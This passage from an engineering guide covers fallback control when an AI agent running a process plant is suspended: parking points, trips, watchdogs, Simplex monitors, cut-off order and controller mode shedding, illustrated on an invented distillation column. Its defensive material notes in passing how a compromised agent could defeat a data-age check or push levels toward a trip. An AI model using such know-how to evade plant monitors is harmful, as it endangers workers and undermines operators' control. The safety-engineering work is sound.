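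Handing control to the operator suits slow processes and tasks that people still do regularly. It fails if the operator can't take over within the time to limit, which depends on far more than the speed of the process. It can also fail if the operator acts quickly but wrongly. Control Global's *Next Steps* quotes a specialist who says that operators often take manual control in an upset because the control system seems slow, and that this often makes things worse. A handover should therefore come with a specific task. On the column, the instruction could be to change the distillate setpoint to the condensate flow minus the reflux flow, and then watch the level.

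### Parking the process

Parking moves the process to a reduced but stable operating point and keeps it there until normal control returns. Ed Marszal, head of the safety consultancy Kenexis, describes a common example in a 2025 episode of the *Kenexis Functional Safety Podcast*. In a fired heater, liquid flows through tubes inside a firebox, and the tubes can overheat and burst if the flow drops. The control system can respond by turning the fuel down to the minimum that keeps a flame lit. The small flame doesn't damage the tubes, and the operators don't have to purge and relight the firebox. The trip that cuts off the fuel remains in place as a backup.

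*Safe-Parking of Nonlinear Process Systems* (Gandhi and Mhaskar, 2008) gives the conditions for choosing such a point. It covers the case where a failed actuator, such as a heating valve stuck shut, prevents the process from staying at its normal operating point until someone repairs the actuator. The method relies on stability regions. An operating point's stability region is the set of process states from which a given controller, within the limits of its valves and heaters, can reliably bring the process to that point.

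A parking point has to meet two conditions:

1. When the fault occurs, the process must be inside the stability region of the parking point, using only the actuators that still work.
2. The parking point must be inside the stability region of the normal operating point, using all the actuators.

The first condition ensures that the plant can reach the parking point, and the second that it can return to normal operation. Engineers can check the second in advance, but the first depends on where the process is when the fault happens. In their main theorem, Gandhi and Mhaskar require the whole stability region of the parking point to lie inside the normal one, so that the plant can switch back as soon as the repair is finished. They also allow a looser version, in which the parking controller keeps running until the process has entered the normal region.

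They demonstrated the method on a simulated reactor that normally runs at 393 K with 0.447 kmol/m³ of reactant. With the heating valve failed shut, they compared two parking points, one at 396 K and 1.05 kmol/m³ and the other at 393 K and 0.93 kmol/m³. The points look similar, and the controller could hold the reactor at either, but after the repair the reactor could return to normal operation only from the second. A plant parked at an arbitrary stable point may therefore be unable to resume normal operation once the fault is fixed.

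If several parking points qualify, Gandhi and Mhaskar choose the one with the lowest total cost of getting there, staying there and returning. The longer the repair, the more the cost of staying matters relative to the cost of returning. When an AI agent is suspended, the best parking point could therefore be different for a server restart than for the 18-day withdrawal of Claude Fable 5.

Their theory needs some adaptation for agents. When an agent is suspended, the valves usually still work and only the controller is missing, so a parking point may be easier to reach. But the plant must have another controller ready to take the process there and hold it. The second condition is harder to meet because the stability region of a learned agent may be unknown. A cautious substitute is to park only at points from which engineers have tested the agent's return. The original theorem also assumes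 exact measurements and a correct model. A later article, *Safe-parking of nonlinear process systems*, extends the method to handle uncertainty and limited measurements.

The invented column could fall back to half load, with 24 m³/h of condensate, 14 of reflux and 10 of distillate. The drum would still be an integrating process and need level control, but a 25% surge would add 6 m³/h instead of 12 and would cause a trip after 54 minutes instead of 27. Half load might be too low for some columns, because liquid can start to leak through the holes in the trays if too little vapour rises through them. Engineers have to find the lowest load that works before they rely on it.

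### Shutdown, trips and fail-safe design

A sequenced shutdown stops the process in a planned order. On the column, this might mean cutting the steam and the feed first, while the reflux and distillate pumps continue to draw down the drum. A sequenced shutdown is the right choice if the suspension will last longer than the plant can stay parked, or if there is no stable point to park at. Vyas and Mercangöz found four scenarios, all involving a loss of condenser cooling, in which no single action they evaluated could save the run. In such cases, an early, orderly stop is probably better than repeatedly trying to save the run.

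An orderly shutdown needs time and working controls. If cutting the steam takes 10 minutes to bring the condensate back below 48 m³/h, a shutdown during the surge has to begin within about 17 minutes. This cautiously assumes that the level rises at its full rate throughout that time, until the condensate is back below 48 m³/h. Waiting for the 18-minute alarm before deciding to shut down may therefore leave too little time.

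A trip is the fastest and most disruptive choice. It is right when the process reaches its limit, or when nobody can tell what state the process is in and waiting would be dangerous. But a trip can fail, and restarting the process has its own hazards.

Trips and shutdowns are examples of fail-safe design, in which equipment moves to a position chosen to be safe when something fails. A coolant valve typically fails open, and a steam valve fails closed. In fail-operational design, a function continues after a failure because something else takes it over. Alhazmi points out that a driverless train can rely on stopping safely, but a chemical plant can't resolve an abnormal situation simply by stopping.

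The first edition of IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems, also notes in its definitions that some safe states exist only as long as someone or something keeps controlling the process (IEC, 2003).

The drum shows how fail-safe and fail-operational design can conflict. Engineers might choose a distillate valve that fails closed, to avoid feeding a fire downstream. But if it closes while the column is boiling normally, 20 m³/h of liquid no longer leaves the drum, and the level reaches the trip in about 16 minutes. The column therefore needs fail-operational level control while it is boiling, and a fail-safe trip that stops the steam if that control is lost as well.

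### Batch processes

A batch process makes its product in steps, such as filling a vessel, heating it, letting the contents react and emptying it, so it has no steady operating point to fall back to. The batch-control standard ISA-88 gives a set of states in which a step can wait or end. Its first part (ISA, 2010) covers the modes and states of equipment and procedures.

E Tech Group's *Understanding S88 States* groups "held" and "paused" as quiescent states, in which the step waits, and "stopped", "aborted" and "complete" as final ones. The commands that lead to them differ in how quickly they act and whether the step can continue:

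| Command | What happens | Can the step continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The step runs on to the next planned stopping point and waits there | Yes |
| Hold | Special logic brings the step to a known waiting condition | Yes, after a restart |
| Stop | The step ends early, in a controlled way | No |
| Abort | The step ends as fast as possible, with less regard for the product | No |

Equipment takes time to reach the waiting condition. Sepasoft's batch software has separate states for "holding" and "held", so the system that sends the command can detect whether the equipment has finished responding. If the agent normally sends the commands, the batch software should start the hold itself when the agent is lost.

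When a hold stops the recipe, reactants already in the vessel continue to react and may need cooling throughout. Cells in a fermenter still need oxygen, and a resin can set solid if it is held too long. For such steps, the holding logic has to keep controlling the cooling, air or stirring, and engineers should set a maximum hold time, after which the plant finishes the step by another method or ends it.

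*Safe Parking of Batch Processes* adapts the parking idea to this problem by having the controller use whatever actions remain after a fault to keep the batch in conditions from which it can still reach the desired end point. The paper demonstrates this on a batch reactor and a bioreactor. For an agent, this means choosing the fallback separately for each step, since holding may be harmless while the vessel is filling but ruin the batch an hour later.

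### Relying on the safety system alone

Koelemij (2026), in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, argues that a controller should never be its own last safeguard, and that independent protection must stay outside the AI's authority. This is a good reason to have a safety system that can trip the column. Whether the plant can use that trip for every suspension, instead of building an elaborate fallback, depends on how often the trip would have to act.

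Suppose the agent is suspended 12 times a year, and each suspension has a 1 in 10 chance of triggering the safety trip. Suspensions then add an average of 12 × 0.1 = 1.2 demands a year, where a demand is an occasion on which the safety system has to act. IEC 61511 defines low-demand mode as no more than one demand a year, according to NTNU (2025), a paper from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. Suspensions alone would therefore take the trip out of low-demand mode.

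The limit matters because of how engineers calculate the risk. In low-demand mode they use

hazardous events per year = demands per year × probability that the trip fails on demand

A trip at the lowest of the standard's four safety integrity levels fails on between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 demands. At 1 in 10, 1.2 demands a year would give 0.12 hazardous events a year, or about one every eight years. The formula also relies on periodic tests finding most hidden faults before the trip has to act, which becomes less likely as demands become more frequent. Above one demand a year, IEC advises using the criteria for continuous mode, which limit the safety function's hourly rate of dangerous failures. IEC (2016), a corrigendum to the second edition, gives the same advice for high-demand mode.

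In another episode of his podcast, Marszal calls the one-year threshold technically wrong and argues that the frequency of testing should decide the mode. On that view, a plant that tests its trip every two years has an even clearer problem, because it would expect 2.4 demands from the agent between tests.

The standard also limits how much risk reduction a plant can claim for a better fallback. Marszal explains that a plant may credit an ordinary control system, as a protection layer, with reducing risk by a factor of at most 10. The 1 in 10 chance assumed above is therefore the best figure the plant could claim for a fallback in its DCS, unless it designed that fallback to IEC 61511. If the DCS caused the suspension, the plant probably shouldn't claim any credit for that fallback. A hot-standby DCS controller doesn't solve this, because Marszal does not accept it as redundancy.

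The agent also changes an assumption that may be years old. IEC 61511 does not allow a hazard study to assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Most companies round this to 0.1 failures a year, according to Marszal's episode on that clause, and he considers that figure pessimistic for real control loops. A study of the column from before the agent would probably have used 0.1 demands a year from lost level control. If that figure still applies to the loops below the agent, the unchanged trip now gets 1.3 demands a year, 13 times as many as before.

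ProcessOnline's *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance* describes a similar case with a process heater. Budget cuts had reduced cleaning of a fuel-gas filter from once a quarter to once a year, and operators recorded five heater trips in five years caused by the clogged filter. The safety system was unchanged and regularly tested, but its design calculation used the wrong demand rate.

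The company running the column could reduce suspensions to eight a year, which would bring the total down to 0.9. It could also design the fallback to IEC 61511, add another independent layer of protection, or requalify the trip for high demand. On a plant with a slower process, far fewer than 1 in 10 suspensions might reach the trip, but the company running it would need to justify the lower figure before using it in a hazard study.

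### When one of several agents stops

A plant with several agents may lose just one of them. *Degradation and Recovery*, a wiki page about advisory agents in nuclear plants, lists what is lost when each agent stops. For example, if the agent that combines the others' findings stops, the operator has to combine them. The page defines four degraded modes, the last of which is operation without any AI, and requires that the operator always be able to do every task unaided.

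Agents that act on the process need the same kind of list, with one addition, because they may depend on each other's corrections. Suppose a second agent learned to set the invented column's steam flow while the first was controlling the drum level. It may make large steam changes because the level agent has always absorbed them. If the level agent stops, the steam agent could cause the surge to 60 m³/h without malfunctioning. The DCS should then restrict the steam agent to small, slow changes or suspend it too. Suspending every agent whenever one stops would be simpler, but it would remove working controllers and give the operator more to do.

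Parking one unit can also disrupt the units connected to it. *Safe-Parking of Networked Process Systems with Recycle Streams* describes a process in which two reactors feed a separator and some material returns to the start. When the first reactor had a fault, parking it at a well-chosen point let the downstream unit continue at its normal operating point. When the second reactor had a fault, no parking point could protect the other units, so the whole plant had to be parked.

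Fallback states that are safe individually can create a new hazard when they occur at the same time. IEC requires engineers to identify these combinations, such as several units releasing gas to one flare. If one server runs the agents on all those units, its failure could send every unit to its fallback at once. Engineers can stagger the moves or give the units different fallbacks.

### A decision table for the example

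The table assumes that the company running the hypothetical column has kept the PID level controller in the DCS and has tested parking the column at half load.

| Situation when the agent is suspended | First fallback | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Level reading and last setpoint both sound | PID level controller, starting from the last setpoint | Operator sets the distillate flow |
| Level reading sound, last setpoint suspect | PID level controller, starting from 20 m³/h | Operator sets the distillate flow |
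| Level reading suspect, flows normal | Preset distillate setpoint of 20 m³/h, with someone checking the level at the drum | Park at half load |
| Level reading suspect, flows far from normal | Park at half load, with someone checking the level at the drum | Shut down in sequence |
| PID controller unavailable, last setpoint sound, excess of 1 m³/h (trip after 5.4 hours) | Hold the last setpoint, then hand over to the operator | Park at half load |
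| PID controller unavailable, excess of 12 m³/h (trip after 27 minutes) | Park at half load automatically | Shut down in sequence |
| Condenser cooling lost, or distillate valve stuck closed | Shut down in sequence | Trip |
| Level reaches 2.4 m | Trip | Plant emergency procedure |

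## Detecting that the agent is gone and cutting off its commands

None of these fallbacks can start until the control system detects that the agent has stopped. If an operator switches the agent off, the DCS registers it immediately, but if the agent's server crashes or a network cable comes loose, the DCS receives no message reporting the failure. The distillate-flow controller still shows no error, so the DCS has to infer the loss from the signals that have stopped arriving.

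### Heartbeats, watchdogs and expiring commands

A heartbeat is a regular signal that the agent's software sends to the DCS. If it stops, the agent or its connection has failed. The signal is often a counter that the software raises by one every few seconds. A watchdog timer in the DCS counts down from a preset time, and each heartbeat resets it. If the timer reaches zero, the DCS treats the agent as lost and starts the fallback.

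Engineers can also make the agent's commands expire. Each setpoint has a time limit, after which the DCS stops using it unless the agent has renewed it. This works without a "stop" message, which the fault that cut off the agent might also block.

In *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose similar rules for any control application that uses AI output. Fixed logic specifies when to accept an output, how long to wait for it, and what to do if it is late, invalid or missing. They add that engineers must justify the deadline and the fallback against the dynamics of the process. Their demonstration used a small sorting station, where the conveyor can stop and wait for an operator. A boiling column can't pause like this, so engineers must base its deadline on the time to limit.

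The agent on the hypothetical column writes a setpoint every 60 seconds. Suppose the DCS declares the agent lost after three missed writes, and the condensate surge to 60 m³/h begins just after the last successful write.

time left = time to limit − (missed writes × interval) = 27 − (3 × 1) = 24 minutes

The level rises 0.1 m during those 3 minutes. The remaining 24 minutes have to cover the switch to the new controller and the time it needs to stop the rise.

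A shorter timeout would save some of that level, but it would also suspend healthy agents. If one write in 1,000 goes missing at random, a limit of one missed write would cause about 526 false suspensions over the agent's 525,600 writes a year. A limit of two would cause about one every two years, and a limit of three about one every 1,900 years.

Those last two figures are too optimistic, because in practice writes are lost in clusters. Suppose a network switch restarts once a month and blocks traffic for 90 seconds. Each restart loses one or two writes, depending on the timing. A limit of two missed writes would cause about six false suspensions a year, while a limit of three would cause none. If 1 in 10 suspensions leads to a trip, as assumed earlier, those six would add 0.6 demands a year on the safety system. The lower limit would detect a real loss of the agent one minute sooner, but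 that saves only about 3 cm of level, which hardly seems worth it here. It could well be worth it on a process that reaches its limit in four minutes.

A separate heartbeat every 5 seconds could reveal a dead connection after 15 seconds, when the level has risen by less than 1 cm. The DCS could then check that the fallback is available, and still wait the full 3 minutes before switching. Once it has switched, it shouldn't return control automatically when the writes resume, because a loose cable could then move the column back and forth between two controllers repeatedly.

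### A healthy heartbeat from a stuck agent

A heartbeat shows only that whatever sends it is still running. Many programs send it from a separate routine, which can keep running after the part that calculates setpoints has frozen. An agent built on a language model may be waiting for an answer that never comes while its software resends the previous answer. A gateway can store the last setpoint and keep passing it on after the server behind it has failed. In all these cases, the DCS still receives a setpoint of 20 m³/h every minute while the drum fills.

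A working agent will also send 20 m³/h for hours when the drum is in balance, so the repeated value doesn't prove that anything is wrong. The DCS therefore needs evidence that each setpoint was newly calculated from recent data. The column settings below are invented.

| Check in the DCS | Setting | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the last write | At most 180 s | Dead agent, server or connection |
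| Sequence number | Must rise with every new calculation | Old answer sent again |
| Age of the level reading the agent used | At most 120 s | Working agent with frozen data |
| Setpoint range | 10 to 36 m³/h | Nonsensical values |
| Change per write | At most 3 m³/h | Sudden jumps |
| Drum level | Below 2.16 m | Plausible commands that are wrong |

The sequence number helps only if the routine that calculates the setpoint increments it. If the routine that transmits the setpoint increments it instead, a stale value will arrive with a new number each time.

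The easiest way to check data age is with the DCS's own clock. The DCS attaches a counter to every level reading it sends, and the agent returns that counter with its setpoint. The DCS can then tell which reading the agent used and how old it is, even if the two computers' clocks differ. If the agent also returned the reading itself, the DCS could compare it with its own record. In the earlier example, where an intruder fed the agent false levels, the two would not match, and the DCS could suspend the agent within a minute or so. An intruder who controlled the agent's server could defeat this check by returning the true reading and calculating from a false one.

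Range and rate limits can miss bad commands. A drop in flow from 20 to 17 m³/h passes both limits, but it raises the level by half a metre an hour. Only a check on the process itself can catch such a command.

### When lost data looks like a measurement

The DCS can also act on missing data as if it were a real reading. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that in March 2008 an engineer at the Hatch nuclear plant in the US state of Georgia installed an update on a computer in the plant's business network. The update was supposed to synchronise that computer with a control network, but it briefly reset the control system's data to zero. According to the magazine, the safety system responded to the zeros as if there were too little cooling water and shut the reactor down.

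The plant's notice to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published in the NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008), supports only part of this account. It attributes the shutdown of Unit 2 to a loss of feedwater, the water pumped into the reactor. The safety system was responding to a real shortage, because the water level fell to about 60 inches below the instrument's zero mark before emergency systems restored it. The top of the fuel is about 150 inches below that mark. When the plant sent the notice, it was still investigating why the feedwater had stopped.

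The accounts would be consistent if the zeros reached the water supply controls and made them cut off the flow. That seems a likely explanation, but neither source gives it.

A false zero reading can make the fallback control cause the hazard it is meant to prevent. Suppose a broken link makes the drum level in the invented column read 0 m when it is really 1.5 m. The PID level controller closes the distillate valve because the drum appears empty, and the real level reaches the trip in about 16 minutes, as it did when the valve failed closed. To avoid this, the DCS should mark a reading as bad when its source stops responding, and the PID controller should not act on a bad reading. The "level reading suspect" rows of the decision table then apply.

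A frozen reading is harder to notice than one that drops to zero. The same NRC report records that control room displays at another plant, Turkey Point in Florida, stopped updating that evening. An operator noticed, but restarting the displays and their computers didn't fix the problem. Showing the age of each value would make such a fault easier to spot.

### Switching while the process can still recover

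The drum-level check in the table is a small example of the Simplex architecture, which has three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified, a simple safety controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares Simplex to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes it as a software architecture for process control, about 20 years old at the time. Researchers usually cite a 2001 paper by Lui Sha for it, as *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) does.

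Simplex suits AI agents because engineers don't have to prove anything about the agent. They have to prove that the safety controller can rescue the process from any state in which the monitor might hand it over. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines those states as follows. Let x be the state of the process, such as its levels, temperatures and flows. The admissible set A contains every state that satisfies all the safety constraints and operating limits. The recoverable set R is a part of A with this property:

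if x(0) is in R and the safety controller is in charge, then x(t) is in R for all t ≥ 0

From a state in R, the safety controller can keep the process within its limits indefinitely. A state can be admissible without being recoverable, because the process may still be within its limits but moving towards one too fast for the safety controller to stop it, even if control switches immediately.

On the column, the safety controller is the PID level controller. Suppose it may raise the distillate flow by at most 1 m³/h each minute, to avoid upsetting the equipment downstream. In the surge it must raise the flow from 20 to 32 m³/h, which takes 12 minutes. The excess flow shrinks steadily from 12 m³/h to zero, averaging 6 m³/h, so another 1.2 m³ collects in the drum and the level rises by 0.2 m. With the trip at 2.4 m, the column is recoverable only if the PID controller takes over below 2.2 m.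 If the monitor switched control only at 2.3 m, the column would trip even though the PID controller was working correctly.

The monitor also needs a margin, because it checks the level only at intervals. The same paper on multi-agent systems describes a common way to set one:

margin = fastest possible rate of change × time between checks

If the monitor checks the column once a minute and the level can rise by 2 m an hour, the margin is just over 3 cm, which gives the 2.16 m in the table. The level must also stay within the recoverable set during the three-minute timeout. If the agent stopped during the surge with the level already at 2.15 m, waiting for three missed writes would let the level reach 2.25 m, which is too high. The level check would switch to fallback control at 2.16 m without waiting for the timeout.

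The recoverable set depends on which disturbances engineers allow for. If the distillate valve passes only 28 m³/h when fully open, a lasting surge to 60 m³/h leaves no recoverable level, and the monitor has to start parking or shutdown instead.

Most processes have more than one important variable, so the boundary isn't a single number. For a linear safety controller, engineers can use an ellipsoid, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains:

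xᵀPx < 1

Here x is a list of deviations from the normal operating point, and P is a matrix that engineers calculate from a model of the process and the controller's gains. With two variables, the boundary is an ellipse. A high level might then be acceptable if it is falling but not if it is rising.

The proven safe region is usually smaller than the true one, so the monitor will sometimes suspend an agent that was in no danger of losing control of the process. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, try to reduce these unnecessary suspensions by preparing several safety controllers and working out the safe region for the current conditions while the system runs. Another approach is to calculate during operation every state the system could reach in the next few moments, and to switch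 to the safety controller only if one of them is unsafe.

Simplex belongs to a family of methods called run-time assurance, which check a controller while it runs instead of proving it correct beforehand. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground by taking over with a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre. Its backup controller continuously computes a safe response, so one is ready when the monitor triggers a takeover.

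Some run-time assurance systems use a safety filter, which leaves the agent in charge and changes its commands only as much as safety requires. Jäger and colleagues note that such filters can cause chattering, or rapid switching back and forth. A filter can correct a setpoint that is slightly too low, but it cannot help when the agent has stopped sending setpoints, so a plant that uses one still needs a fallback controller.

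The theory is better developed than the evidence from process plants. *S3A* (2012) lists uses of Simplex in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics. Jäger and colleagues tested their version on path tracking for mobile robots and report that it stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults. The closest process-control test with figures is probably Alhazmi's, in which the main language model kept the simulated plant within its limits in all 39 episodes. A program vetted the model's proposed commands but did not hand over to a verified controller. The result therefore supports using an outside check, but it doesn't show that a Simplex switch would protect a real column.

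### Keeping the fallback separate from the agent

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the safety controller and monitor run correctly. The original design protected only against faults in the complex controller. If all three run on one computer, a crash or an intruder can disable the fallback along with the agent. *S3A* describes a later version, System-Level Simplex, that runs the safety controller and monitor on a separate processor.

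The network matters as much as the computer. On 19 August 2006, operators manually shut down Unit 3 of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama after both of its recirculation pumps stopped. According to the NRC notice quoted by OODA Loop, the controllers for the pump drives had stopped responding, and the controller for a water-purifying unit had failed at the same time. The water-purifying unit's controller was one of a redundant pair, but the pair was connected to the plant's Ethernet network. The Register (2007) reported that this controller appeared to have flooded the network with data. The network was not connected to the outside world, so keeping attackers out would not have prevented the failure.

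Nuclear Engineering International describes a similar overload at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2003. A computer worm spread from a consultant's network and generated so much traffic that a display of safety information was unavailable for five hours. The reactor was not operating at the time. If an agent's network failed this way, operators could lose both the agent and the screen that should show it is gone.

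On the invented column, the watchdog timer, the PID controller and the preset setpoint should all be in the DCS. The level signal should reach the PID controller without passing through the agent's gateway. Less obvious dependencies can also cause trouble. The PID controller might use a level reading that the agent's server has filtered to remove noise, or the operators might need the agent's login server to open the manual control screen. Engineers can look for these dependencies by asking what would still work if someone unplugged the agent's server and every network cable attached to it.

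### The order of the cut-off

Once the DCS or a person has decided to suspend the agent, the plant should cut it off in this order:

1. Block the agent's writes at the DCS, and start the fallback in the same action.
2. Discard the commands that are still waiting in queues.
3. Revoke the agent's credentials.
4. Preserve the records.

The block comes first because the DCS is the last point that every command must pass. A block there works even if the agent's server is out of reach or under someone else's control. Revoking credentials first would be less reliable because an open connection may keep working until it next has to authenticate. It is also worth confirming that the block has taken effect, which the DCS can do by comparing the flow controller's active setpoint with the fallback's output. In the sorting study, an agent made a similar mistake to skipping this check when it assumed in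 its report that the system would miss no sensor signals because the program had told the conveyor to stop, although this also depended on when the belt actually stopped.

Some gateways queue messages while the connection is down and deliver them when it returns. After a 30-minute outage, 30 old setpoints could arrive within a few seconds. Expiry times make these harmless, provided the DCS counts from when the agent issued each command, not from when the command arrived.

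The system must also check commands the agent sent just before the cut-off. Liu and colleagues note that a robot may have finished a movement even if its acknowledgement goes missing, so the system must compare the record with the robot's actual state before retrying. For the same reason, an agent should send "set the flow to 21" and never "raise the flow by 1", because repeating an absolute value does no harm.

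Revoking the agent's credentials stops it from reaching other systems, such as the maintenance database or a second unit. This step is unnecessary for a brief network fault. The fallback must have its own credentials, or revoking the agent's could stop the fallback too.

Preserving records is the last step, but it limits how staff can carry out the earlier ones. They should copy the queued commands before deleting them, and save the agent's logs and working memory before anyone restarts the server. A restart may bring the agent back sooner, but it can erase the evidence of what went wrong.

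### Immediate cut-off or orderly handover

Security staff generally want to cut off an untrusted agent at once, because while it stays connected it can send more bad commands, reach other machines or alter its logs. An intruder who sees a handover under way might also act quickly. On the invented column, an intruder who sent the lowest permitted setpoint, 10 m³/h, would bring the drum to its trip point in about 32 minutes. A ten-minute handover would use almost a third of that time.

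Process staff have good reason to want an orderly handover, because cutting off the agent can itself cause physical harm. The agent may be halfway through starting a pump or holding a temporary setpoint. If nothing replaces it, the process continues from whatever condition it was in.

A security response can fail to account for the state of the industrial process. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a defensive AI agent from a research project at Sweden's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, trained on a replica of an industrial network with two water tanks. The agent uses six counts of network traffic to infer how far an intruder has got. It can then reset a supervisory computer, a tank process, or every computer in the supervisory and control networks. A reset reboots the machine, renews its credentials and changes its network address, which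 can briefly interrupt operations. None of the six counts measures a tank level, so the agent cannot tell whether it is dangerous to reset at a given moment. The researchers left operational safety to future work.

Poor information pushes security staff towards drastic action too, such as the overly broad suspensions that the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) warns of. Pogorelec suggests a console showing the probability that an intruder has taken over each machine, which could help without any AI.

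A fallback that is always ready removes most of the conflict. If the column's PID controller runs continuously in the DCS with its own level reading, it can take over within a second or so, given the right starting value. Security staff can then cut off the agent immediately, and the level stays below the 2.1 m alarm even if the surge begins at that moment. This works only if the process is still in the recoverable set, the fallback is out of the intruder's reach, and the PID controller can do everything the agent was doing at the time of the cut-off. If all three hold, there is little reason to delay the cut-off for the sake of the process.

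If the intruder may have reached the DCS itself, the fallback is no more trustworthy than the agent. The plant then needs an orderly shutdown under local control, with the separate safety system ready to trip the column.

The hardest case is an agent that is partway through a task that no fallback can finish. An orderly handover may then be worth some security risk. To limit that risk, the plant can immediately cut the agent's access to everything except the one value it still has to control, and the DCS can narrow the permitted range for that value. On the column, with the normal 48 m³/h of condensate, the original range of 10 to 36 m³/h would let a hostile agent raise the level from 1.5 m to 2.16 m in about 24 minutes. With a temporary range of 18 to 22 m³/h, the same rise would take about two hours. The operators might then get 30 minutes to take over. After that, the DCS would block the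 agent whether or not they had finished, and park the column if nobody had control.

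## Transferring control without disturbing the process

Once the DCS has blocked the agent's writes, the distillate-flow controller needs setpoints from another source. The first new setpoint should normally match the agent's last one. If the new source starts from the wrong value, the flow jumps, possibly during a disturbance.

### Controller modes

A controller's mode determines where its setpoint and output come from. In Foundation Fieldbus, a digital network standard for plant instruments and valves, controllers are built from software units called function blocks, each with its own mode. The table shows how the five main modes, as described in Endress+Hauser's *ControlCare Application Designer* (2010), apply to the flow controller on the invented column.

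| Mode | Who or what chooses the setpoint | Who or what moves the valve |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Not in use | Operator |
| Automatic | Operator | Flow controller |
| Cascade | PID level controller | Flow controller |
| Remote cascade | Agent | Flow controller |
| Remote output | Not in use | Agent |

The column's agent writes setpoints, so the flow controller normally runs in remote cascade. An agent that sets valve positions directly, like the one at Yokkaichi, would need remote output or an equivalent.

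Remote modes can bypass limits that apply to operators. According to NI's *Fieldbus Parameters (in alphabetical order)*, remote output bypasses the limits on value and rate of change in the block that drives the valve. In remote cascade, a PID block applies its high and low setpoint limits only if engineers have selected "Obey SP limits if Cas or RCas". The PID block in Rosemount's *Foundation Fieldbus Blocks* (2000) doesn't support that option, but the configuration screen doesn't distinguish unsupported options from supported ones. Engineers who rely on the flow controller to keep the column between 10 and 36 m³/h should therefore test it away from the running plant by sending it a setpoint of 40 m³/h.

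Each block also has a target mode, which is the mode someone has requested, and an actual mode. The two differ when the block can't run as requested, for example because an input is missing.

### Mode shedding

Mode shedding is a controller's automatic change to a lower mode, meaning one closer to manual operation, when it loses its remote source of commands. The fieldbus manuals rank the modes in the opposite order, with manual at a higher priority than automatic and the remote modes at the lowest, so in their terms a block sheds to a higher-priority mode.

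A timer called SHED_RCAS sets how long a block in remote cascade waits for a new setpoint before it sheds, or switches to its fallback mode. On the column, the timer would be set to 180 seconds, the timeout engineers chose for detecting the agent's loss. The block also sheds if a setpoint arrives with a bad status, so a monitor that has found a fault can mark the setpoint bad and start the fallback before the timer expires.

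The timer belongs to the device's resource block, and Rosemount notes that a device has only one. All the loops in one device therefore share a timeout, which has to be set for the loop closest to its limit. Endress+Hauser's manual lists a separate timer, SHED_ROUT, for remote output. NI names SHED_ROUT in one entry and SHED_RCAS in another for the same purpose, which is a good reason to time a real disconnection before relying on either.

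A setting called SHED_OPT determines where the block goes. It offers four destinations:

| Option | Mode after the loss | Result on the invented column |
|---|---|---|
| Normal shed | Next permitted mode that is not remote | Cascade, if permitted, so the PID level controller takes over |
| Shed to Auto | Automatic | The flow stays at its last setpoint and nothing corrects the level |
| Shed to Manual | Manual | The valve stays where it is and nothing corrects the flow or the level |
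| Shed to retained target | The earlier target mode that the block has stored | Cascade, if that is the stored mode |

Each destination comes in two versions. With "normal return", the block goes back to the remote mode once the outside computer has reconnected and completed an initialisation procedure. With "no return", the block's target mode also changes, and someone has to select the remote mode again.

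The same eight choices appear in ManualsLib's *Parameter description*, a page from a manual for a valve-mounted device. The device's default is a ninth setting, "Uninitialized", which prevents the block from entering remote cascade. Someone therefore has to choose a fallback before an agent can send the block a setpoint. The manuals define "retained target" differently. ManualsLib describes it as a move to the next possible mode, as in a normal shed, while NI describes a move to the next mode stored in the block's target field.

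The best choice for the column is a normal shed with no return, provided that cascade is on the flow controller's list of permitted modes. If someone has removed cascade from the list, the block sheds to automatic instead, and nothing corrects the level.

### Releasing a command in a building system

BACnet, a communication standard for building automation, lets several programs or people command the same point, such as a chilled-water setpoint. Each such point has a list of 16 slots called a priority array. Slot 1, for manual life-safety commands, has the highest priority and slot 16 the lowest. The device uses the value in the highest-priority slot that isn't empty, and if all 16 are empty it uses a stored default, according to the OPC Foundation's *Command Prioritization*.

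In an invented example, an agent writes a setpoint of 8 °C to slot 10, the building's ordinary program writes 7 °C to slot 14, and the default is 6.5 °C. The agent gives up control by writing an empty value, NULL, to slot 10, as Beckhoff's *Command prioritization* explains. The setpoint then changes to 7 °C, or to 6.5 °C if the ordinary program has also released its slot.

This makes an orderly release simple, since nobody has to tell the device which controller comes next. But a crashed agent doesn't write NULL, and neither OPC Foundation nor Beckhoff mentions a timer that clears an abandoned slot, so 8 °C could stay in force indefinitely. The building system needs its own watchdog to empty the agent's slots.

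An old override can also block the fallback. In an example from Siemens, a user has to release a value at priority 4 before a command at priority 8 can take effect. If a technician has left such an override in place, releasing the agent's slot changes nothing. A restart, by contrast, empties all the slots, according to Chipkin's *Changing the BACnet Present Value*, so the device uses its default until a program writes to it again. Engineers should choose that default as carefully as any other fallback setpoint.

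Some points have no priority array. ASHRAE's BACnet standard once did not specify what such points must do when they receive a release command, and ASHRAE (2025) issued an interpretation on this case. The release is worth testing on every point the agent writes to.

The array selects a value but doesn't smooth the change. In the example, the setpoint goes from 8 °C to 7 °C in one step. A chiller may tolerate that, but a more sensitive process would need a ramp or a controller that starts from the last command.

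### Starting from the agent's last command

A bumpless transfer switches controllers without a sudden change in the output to the process. For a PI controller, which is a PID controller without the derivative term, whether the transfer is bumpless depends on the starting value of the integral term.

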